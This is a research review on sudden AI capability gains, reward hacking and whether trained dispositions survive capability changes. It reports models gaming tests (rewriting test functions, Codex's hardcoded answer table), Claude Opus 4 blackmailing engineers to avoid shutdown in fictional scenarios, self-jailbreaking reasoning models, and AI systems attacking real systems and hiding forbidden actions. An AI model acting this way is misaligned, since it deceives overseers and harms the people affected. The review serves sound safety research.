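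People outside the company may not hear about a gain until much later. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

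The law now requires some disclosure. Maheshwari and colleagues list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as frameworks that require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use.

### After release

Even when a model's parameters stay fixed, people can get more out of it with better prompts, tools, memory, longer computation or many copies working together. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

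compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that training alone would have needed to reach the improved score. Most of the techniques examined were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Prompting a model to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks. It required no further training but made each answer about ten times as expensive.

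Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' results and were not very confident in any single estimate. The gains could also be very narrow. The training that produced InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks. Like many of the other examples, it involved fine-tuning, which requires access to the model's parameters. But fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people could afford to improve a powerful model than to build one.

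More recent measurements isolate the effect of longer computation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with different token budgets on cybersecurity tasks and estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sixfold increase would take about a year, but the larger budget produced it without any change to the model.

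Overall success rates rose steadily with the token budget, but a single task can still have a threshold. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. With a small budget, agents therefore fail the longest tasks first, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that they lack the ability to complete them.

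Longer computation helps much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised computing budgets well beyond those typical of published evaluations. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by about the same on FrontierMath, though they used only 12 FrontierMath problems. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and HealthBench, a medical one. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro already allow large budgets, while on HealthBench the models stopped improving within the usual small budget.

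AISI thinks the gains are largest when an agent can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not. Someone attacking a computer system often gets this kind of feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails.

Older reasoning models probably stopped benefiting from more reasoning once they had used as many tokens on a task as they had in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some newer models keep improving far past that point, and calls this compute extrapolation. A model might train with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task and still do better with a million. Its developer then can't assume that testing for dangerous abilities with 100,000 tokens will show everything the model can do.

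Testing at high budgets is expensive mainly because evaluators need to run many tasks many times. In cybersecurity experiments that AISI reported, most runs cost no more than $20 on average, though some of the hardest challenges approached $100. An attacker can spend the whole budget on one target and needs only one success.

After release, a customer may be the first to see a gain and doesn't have to tell anyone. Developers can still monitor accounts and block requests on models they host. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, uses classifiers to detect requests for help with hacking and passes them to a weaker model. Developers can also tighten these controls or withdraw the model, but they can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

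### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example of capability gained by using a model at greater scale comes from OpenAI. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave each group a different version of the question. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups.

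The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, 1,300 times the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues gave a model for one attempt at a task. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few customers would spend that much, but a government or a large criminal group could.

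It is hard to know how much of this came from running many agents, because OpenAI did not report how a single agent, or 10,000 copies of an older model, would have done. OpenAI had started training the model only four days before the effort began, and described the model's performance as a "step change". During the effort, it switched the agents to a version with more training. The result may therefore combine a gain within training, a gain over the previous generation and a gain from many copies working together.

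### Which is most likely?

| When the gain comes | Speed | Who can see it first | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within training | Possibly between two checkpoints | The developer, if it tests for the ability | Nearly everything, if isolation holds |
| Between generations | All at once for the new model's users | Staff, often weeks before the public | Access to the model, but not what it has already done |
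| After release | Gradual as budgets grow, or overnight for someone who spends far more | Whoever finds the new use | Access to hosted models, but not downloaded copies |

Based on the published evidence, a broad jump in capability is most likely between model generations. The two clearest jumps so far came with new models, o1 and Mythos Preview. Evidence for a broad jump within a training run is much weaker, since most of it comes from small networks and narrow skills. But developers publish few results from intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders would probably not know if such a jump had happened during training.

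Large gains after release are well documented, but they occur mostly in certain kinds of task and depend on how much people spend. They probably don't account for most of the progress from one model to the next (Redwood Research, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*).

A jump between generations can also increase the gains that follow release. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra computation, and that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the large budget than with the small one. Davidson and colleagues had proposed that developers allow for later improvements with a safety buffer, applying protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. A buffer based on the previous model's gains after release could be too small for its successor.

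## Can misbehaviour begin abruptly at a capability threshold?

Claude Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have been more inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, only more capable when it did. More worryingly, extra capability could change what a system does, so that behaviour that was good in every weaker version turns bad at a definite point. Researchers have deliberately produced this effect by training AI systems on rewards with a known flaw.

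### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most direct test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to Covid-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one they defined a true reward, which captured what the designer wanted, and at least one proxy reward, a plausible but flawed substitute. They trained networks of different sizes on the proxy alone, then scored them on the true reward. The number of parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation.

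Larger networks tended to earn more of the proxy reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Abrupt fall |
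| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Covid-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No fall |
| Covid-19 | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Gradual fall |

The clearest example is a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp, in which a neural network controls some of the cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic did not have to slow down.

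An example with invented numbers shows why this increases the reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone drives at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stays stopped on the ramp and the other 20 drive at 30, the average is 28.6, so the reward is higher.

In the Covid-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because early restrictions could be politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Whether these two cases count as misbehaviour depends on what the designer wanted. The other three abrupt falls all came from traffic simulations,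 so the four abrupt falls in nine cases are less varied evidence than they might seem.

The networks were also tiny by modern standards. Pan and colleagues' well-behaved reference network for the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. The reward was wrong from the start, though the smaller networks did not exploit it, so greater ability did not corrupt aims that had once been good.

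### Why the change can be sudden

Training favours whichever strategy earns the most training reward among those the network can find and carry out. If the network becomes able to use a strategy that earns more, it switches to that strategy. The true reward, which measures what the designer cares about, then drops abruptly because the two strategies affect it very differently.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy reward rose rapidly at the same point as the true reward fell. This suggests that the bad strategy was new to the larger networks. If it had been available all along and had slowly overtaken the good one, the proxy reward would have risen smoothly through the switch. However, stopping a car is not difficult, so the smaller networks may have been able to carry out the strategy but failed to discover it in training.

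A theoretical result helps explain why a flaw can stay harmless until a system improves. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if some change in behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward. They proved that if every possible behaviour is available, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. If only a finite set of behaviours is available, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

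One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but earns a reward only for the attic. If the robot can clean only one room, the owner gets one clean room whichever it picks, so pursuing the reward does no harm. Once it can clean two, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. The reward has become hackable without anyone changing it. This doesn't mean that the robot will leave two rooms dirty, because a reward counts as hackable if a higher reward could go with a worse result.

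*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason why misbehaviour can begin abruptly. It represents all possible behaviours in a simple environment as a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward is a direction, and full training ends at the corner furthest in that direction. If a flaw in the reward tilts the direction slightly, the same corner may still be the furthest, but past a critical angle the trained system jumps to a different corner. A slightly larger flaw can therefore do much more damage, although here the flaw is changing and not the system's ability.

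Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell at some point during optimisation in only 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments. That figure includes gradual falls.

### When manipulation starts to pay

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economics of employment contracts to AI. In its model, an AI agent divides limited effort among the many things that make its work good, only some of which its evaluators can measure. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluators don't measure. They then ask when the agent would start to make the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to check.

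They propose a threshold, B*, above which an agent gains more from manipulation than from further honest work. A weak agent gains most from doing the work better, but as its budget grows, each extra unit of honest effort adds less.

For example, suppose x units of honest effort earn a score of 10√x, while each unit of manipulation earns one point. The next unit of honest effort adds about 5/√x, which is more than one point until x reaches 25. Suppose also that each unit of manipulation reduces the real value to the user by half a point.

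| Agent's budget | Honest effort | Manipulation | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 25 | 11 | 61 | 44.5 |
| 64 | 25 | 39 | 89 | 30.5 |

Beyond a budget of 25, the score keeps rising but the user gets less and less. Wang and Huang call such a range a capability trap. Only the agent's budget has changed, not its goals. Manipulation starts at a definite point in this example but grows gradually from zero, so someone testing an agent with a budget of 26 would see very little of it.

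Wang and Huang present the threshold as a conjecture. They have not proved that the advantage of manipulation grows steadily enough with capability to give a single crossing point, and they have not tested the conjecture experimentally. The result also depends on how manipulation is rewarded. If its reward were also 10√x, the agent would do some manipulation at every budget, and there would be no threshold.

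### Language models that return to cheating

Widely used reasoning models such as o3 had already hacked their rewards. Experiments on smaller models show more clearly when this behaviour starts.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests that the models could exploit. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was cheating in 8% of its answers, one with 7 billion in 48%, and one with 14 billion in 65%. They describe the pattern as threshold-like, but they tested no model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a steady rise would look much the same.

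They also tested whether a model that has learned to cheat still responds to changes in the reward. Partway through training, they switched the 14-billion-parameter model to a reward that used the complete tests, and the share of cheating answers fell from 40% to 3%. But the model had not lost the ability to cheat. When they restored the flawed reward, the share returned to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

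Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined how much the scarcity of honest success matters. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. The models earned most of their reward by passing all the tests, but they also had permission to rewrite the test function, which nobody prompted them to use. Training went through three stages:

- **Failed cheating (about steps 0–10):** The models often rewrote the tests, but included checks that their own solutions failed.
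- **Retreat (about steps 10–25):** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **Return (from about step 25):** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. By the end of training, one model cheated on 99.9% of test problems and the other on 78.9%. Versions trained without access to the tests solved only 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems, so honest attempts would rarely have succeeded.

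Wu and Tang then changed how much reward honest work could bring. On easier problems, the stronger model never returned to cheating, but the weaker one still did. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update, both models returned to cheating sooner, and tighter limits shortened the delay further. This is good evidence that scarce reward for honest work helped cause the return to cheating, at least in a setting where cheating was unusually easy. Because the abrupt change came during training, it does not show that larger models would cheat more, and on the easier problems only the weaker model returned to cheating.

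A larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that models began cheating earlier when trained on easy problems before hard ones than under many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when there are few honest successes to compete with cheating.

### Stronger models that cheat less

*SpecBench*, a set of 30 large programming tasks, provides some evidence against a capability threshold. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests that covered each feature of a program separately, then scored the finished program on hidden tests that combined the features. They define the reward hacking gap as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap disappeared.

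This trend partly reflects programming skill rather than honesty. Deliberate exploits were less common than programs whose features worked separately but not together, and they were rare overall. A model that programs better would make fewer such mistakes, however inclined it was to cheat. The trend therefore doesn't show that stronger models are less willing to cheat when they can.

Deliberate cheating could still be drastic. When OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

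Another benchmark, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), separates willingness to cheat from skill. Its programming tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On the more realistic tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with directly contradictory tests. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so capability was not the only influence.

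### What decides between the two patterns

A variation on the earlier example can produce both patterns. Suppose x units of honest effort still earn a score of 10√x, but cheating now means building one exploit, which takes 30 units, earns a score of 70 and is worthless to the user. An agent with 29 units has to work honestly. With 30 units, it could earn about 55 honestly or 70 by cheating, so it switches to cheating, and the value to the user drops from about 54 to zero. Once the agent has more than 49 units, it switches back because honest work earns more than 70.

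Whether greater capability leads to more cheating therefore depends partly on whether models improve faster at cheating than at honest work. Harder tasks reduce the rewards of honest work, which could cause even a very capable model to start cheating again. In SpecBench, the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

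The nature of the strategy also matters. Blocking the ramp is all or nothing, so the switch is abrupt, whereas a network can increase an insulin dose a little at a time. In Riverraid, there was usually no conflict to exploit. Larger networks that earned reward for surviving without shooting flew better, stayed alive longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. (A few agents did find a bug that kept the plane safely at the start of the level.)

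A sudden change is possible even if the proxy and the true reward usually agree. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell.

Instructions, as well as payoffs, can change a model's behaviour without changing its ability or the tests. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. On the more realistic tasks, giving it a way to flag the problem for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

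### Trying to spot the change

Because the true reward could drop with little warning, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour without measuring that reward. Their detectors classified networks as acceptable or problematic by comparing each one with a trusted network, usually a fairly small one that behaved acceptably. The detectors measured how likely the two networks were to take each action in the same situation, and large differences counted as signs of a problem.

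They measured success by the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen problematic network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, on a traffic bottleneck, but each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. A detector based on average differences scored 45.2% on the Covid-19 task, worse than guessing. One based on the range of differences scored 88.1% there but 57.1% on one of the merging tasks, so someone who did not already know the flaw would have had no way to choose between them.

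These detectors could flag a bad network only after training. Deng and colleagues later forecast, before a training run began, when cheating would take over. They fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the step at which a 4-billion-parameter model would be cheating in at least half its answers. Its predictions of the typical step were off by 11.3% on average. But the method needs earlier runs in the same environment and a reliable way to recognise the cheating, so it can't forecast an exploit that no smaller model has found.

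## Do trained dispositions survive later changes in capability?

Pan and colleagues trained their networks on flawed rewards from the start, so the networks had no good dispositions to lose. Soares's argument concerns a system that already has a good disposition, such as honesty or accepting shutdown, and then changes a great deal internally as it becomes more capable.

### Three possible fates

A trained disposition could persist simply because later training neither rewards nor penalizes it. A model learning algebra, for example, may never face a problem where honesty affects its score.

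A trained disposition could persist in form after a model becomes more capable but apply to the wrong things, because the model's concepts have changed. Suppose a model has learned to accept shutdown by ending its session whenever an operator asks. If it later learns to start copies of itself on other computers, it could still end every session on request while other copies keep running.

New training could also overwrite the disposition because the two conflict. For example, if a model stops when told to, it leaves its task unfinished, so training with a grader that rewards only finished tasks will favour carrying on.

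Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a formula that covers both persistence and overwriting. They consider reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, then after ideal training the share of each kind of response is proportional to

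old share × e^(success rate / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a programming model respects its restrictions in 90% of attempts and works around them in 10%. If both approaches succeed equally often, the shares stay the same. If the careful approach succeeds 30% of the time and the reckless one 90%, then with β = 0.2 the careful share falls to 31%.

Cho and colleagues prove that safety does not drift when success and safety are statistically independent. But their proof assumes that training can adjust the response to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on algebra can also change how it answers a request for help with a crime.

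### Refusals after harmless training

Most before-and-after experiments measure refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to score than honesty. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues show how little data this takes. They used two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and gave some copies extra training in refusing. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered unsafely.

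| Model and extra refusal examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

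The damage from fine-tuning depends on the method. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, prevented most of the damage from 100 examples but less of the damage from 5,000.

Changing all the parameters also weakened Llama's other abilities. The version with 256 refusal examples fell from 66% to 52% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Qwen's result is easier to interpret, because the corresponding version lost only 3 points on MMLU while its unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72%.

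Guo and colleagues also trained models on science questions to see whether a skill would fade as fast as refusals do. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% and Llama's from 91% to 77%. This seems to support Soares's view that capability is more robust than alignment. However, both models had scored above 92% before the science training, so most of that skill came from pretraining, and the comparison with refusals is not quite fair.

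Models can lose trained refusals even when the new training data does not conflict with them, though conflict makes the loss worse. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the parameters least resembled that of deliberately harmful training. In the Llama version with 256 refusal examples, training on this selection still raised unsafe answers to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a similar loss in two models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, though harmful training data caused a greater loss.

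One explanation is that refusals share parts of the network with other behaviour. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) identifies attention heads that carry information about both refusing and hallucinating (making up facts). Fine-tuning makes those heads less active because that improves accuracy on the new task, and refusals weaken as a side effect. Such accidental damage is a fourth possible outcome for a disposition.

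Refusal lost through fine-tuning is at least easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests and had lost only the link between recognising them and refusing. In Llama, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew larger.

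Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's state from the undamaged model restored 97% of the preference for refusing, but that state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have restored the preference wherever the damage was.

### Refusals after reasoning training

Training in mathematical or programming reasoning comes closer to the situation Soares describes than training on a hundred Alpaca examples, because only the reasoning training makes a model more capable.

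Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared open reasoning models with the models they were built from, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning models 60–95% of the time. (The threshold was 2 on a scale from 1, completely safe, to 5, so these figures include fairly mild answers.)

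In many of these cases, the model produced a justification for helping before it answered. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user was probably a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Justifications like this came before roughly 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

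The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the same requests were safe, they answered correctly 95–99% of the time. But measurements inside one model showed that its internal signal of harmfulness weakened as it invented innocent explanations, and artificially strengthening that signal restored refusals.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a disposition that persists but applies to the wrong things. The model still treats harmful requests as something to refuse, but new reasoning habits lead it to classify a particular request as harmless. The match is only partial, because the model's concept of harm seems intact. Yong and Bach also found that the training had made the model more compliant in general, which is closer to losing the disposition altogether.

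Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts and found that safety held steady or improved after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. They contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. But two of the model families in which Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking had received only reinforcement learning, so choosing that method does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

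Including some safety data in training may matter more. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Such data may explain why refusals improved in OpenAI's o1-preview, since OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about the company's safety rules.

### The pull of pretraining

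Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that aligned models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour because they saw so much more data in pretraining. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. A small amount of further training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset by an amount proportional to

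1 / size of the dataset

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment training, the fit to the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as much.

In one study, researchers trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with models trained to write positive film reviews. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the trained behaviour initially declined faster in the larger ones. More pretraining data also made the initial decline faster.

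If this trend continued, more capable models would be harder to keep aligned. But the new data taught the opposite of the disposition, so the experiment shows how quickly directly contradictory training overwrites it. It cannot cleanly separate a return towards pretrained behaviour from learning from the unsafe examples.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory by suggesting that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would have said trigger the reversion most strongly. Yet Guo and colleagues' results with harmless data do not show that deeper alignment reverts faster. In five of the six comparisons in the table above, the version with about 10,000 refusal examples ended up safer than the version with 256.

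### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude why* reports that in fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic blamed pretraining for this failure in its own models. The test comes closer to measuring acceptance of shutdown than any test of refusals does.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted of chat. When a model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it probably from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

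Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results over three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons for the good behaviour | About 30 million | 3% |
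| More dilemmas with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the tests, even though the model giving the advice only talked to a user and took no actions. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit covering many other situations, which training on dilemmas like the tests did not do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

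The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate of misaligned actions was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues tracked alignment through later reinforcement learning in four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. The better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the disposition. The experiment therefore could not show whether the disposition would survive training that rewards only results, and they do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in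 such training.

One of the four versions provides a little more evidence. After training on the documents, it was fine-tuned mostly on mathematics, programming and other harmless tasks, and it kept its advantage, though the fine-tuning mixture included a small amount of safety data.

Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had engaged in blackmail on this test. Those models went through full capability training, but Anthropic had also improved their alignment training, so the results do not show whether the disposition would have survived without the improved alignment training.

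Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can pass a test and still misbehave in situations the test does not cover. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could miss such situations and said they had no systematic evidence on whether their methods would keep working as models improved.

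In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging evidence that a method can transfer to a larger model, but it doesn't show that a disposition survives while one model becomes more capable.

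### A test across an abrupt change

All of these experiments used ordinary further training rather than an abrupt reorganisation, in which new mechanisms take over and the network may discard old ones. This happens in grokking's cleanup stage, when memorised answers fade even though they are still correct. None of the studies measured a disposition before and after such a change, or tracked honesty through later training in an unrelated skill.

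A first test could use a small transformer, because researchers already know how to produce abrupt changes in one. They could teach it to decline certain inputs, then train it on other material until a new ability appeared suddenly. They would test it at closely spaced checkpoints to see whether it still declined the original inputs, and whether it also declined inputs of the same kind that it could recognise only with the new ability. If it declined the old inputs but not the new ones, that would suggest that the disposition had survived but had not extended to what the network had since learned to recognise.

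The test would need a comparison group that learned the same ability gradually. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, networks learned without a plateau when most of the mechanism was in place from the start, which suggests a way to create such a group. If both groups lost the disposition equally often, abruptness would not explain the loss. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with many random seeds, and with new training that either did not target the disposition or rewarded its opposite.

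For a large language model, the nearest equivalent would be to train it to be honest or to accept shutdown, then train it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, using no safety data. Reading the model's reasoning might not be enough to tell whether the disposition had survived. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers would also need to examine its internal activity.

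## How would a sudden gain defeat alignment methods tuned on weaker models?

Even if a model stayed honest after a jump in capability, its developers might no longer be able to confirm it. They rely on four kinds of evidence and training, and each depends on an assumption that greater capability can make false.

| Method | Assumption | How greater capability can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human or AI judgement | The judge can tell good work from bad | The work becomes too complex to judge |
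| Behavioural tests | The model acts in tests as it does in real use | The model recognises the tests |
| Safety thresholds | The test still separates safe scores from unsafe ones | Scores reach the top of the test's range |
| A clean record | The model could have done harm and declined | Earlier models never had the ability |

A large capability gain is enough to cause problems for some of these methods, even if it happens slowly. Other methods have noticeably worse problems when the gain is sudden.

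### When the judge is weaker than the model

Methods like the one behind InstructGPT reward the answers that human raters prefer. A rater can compare two short summaries, but nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the human.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. Their measure was

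share of gap recovered = (result − weak score) ÷ (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 70. The strong model has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or half the gap. A strong model that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues hoped a strong model would do more than copy its weak supervisor's labels, because a model that can write complicated code can presumably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to draw out an ability the model already has. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, strong models could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not far behind, but almost none with the smallest supervisors.

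The third task, the closest to real alignment work, was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. InstructGPT's method turns this judgement into a reward. The models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was fairly small, so weak supervision worked badly on this task without any jump in capability.

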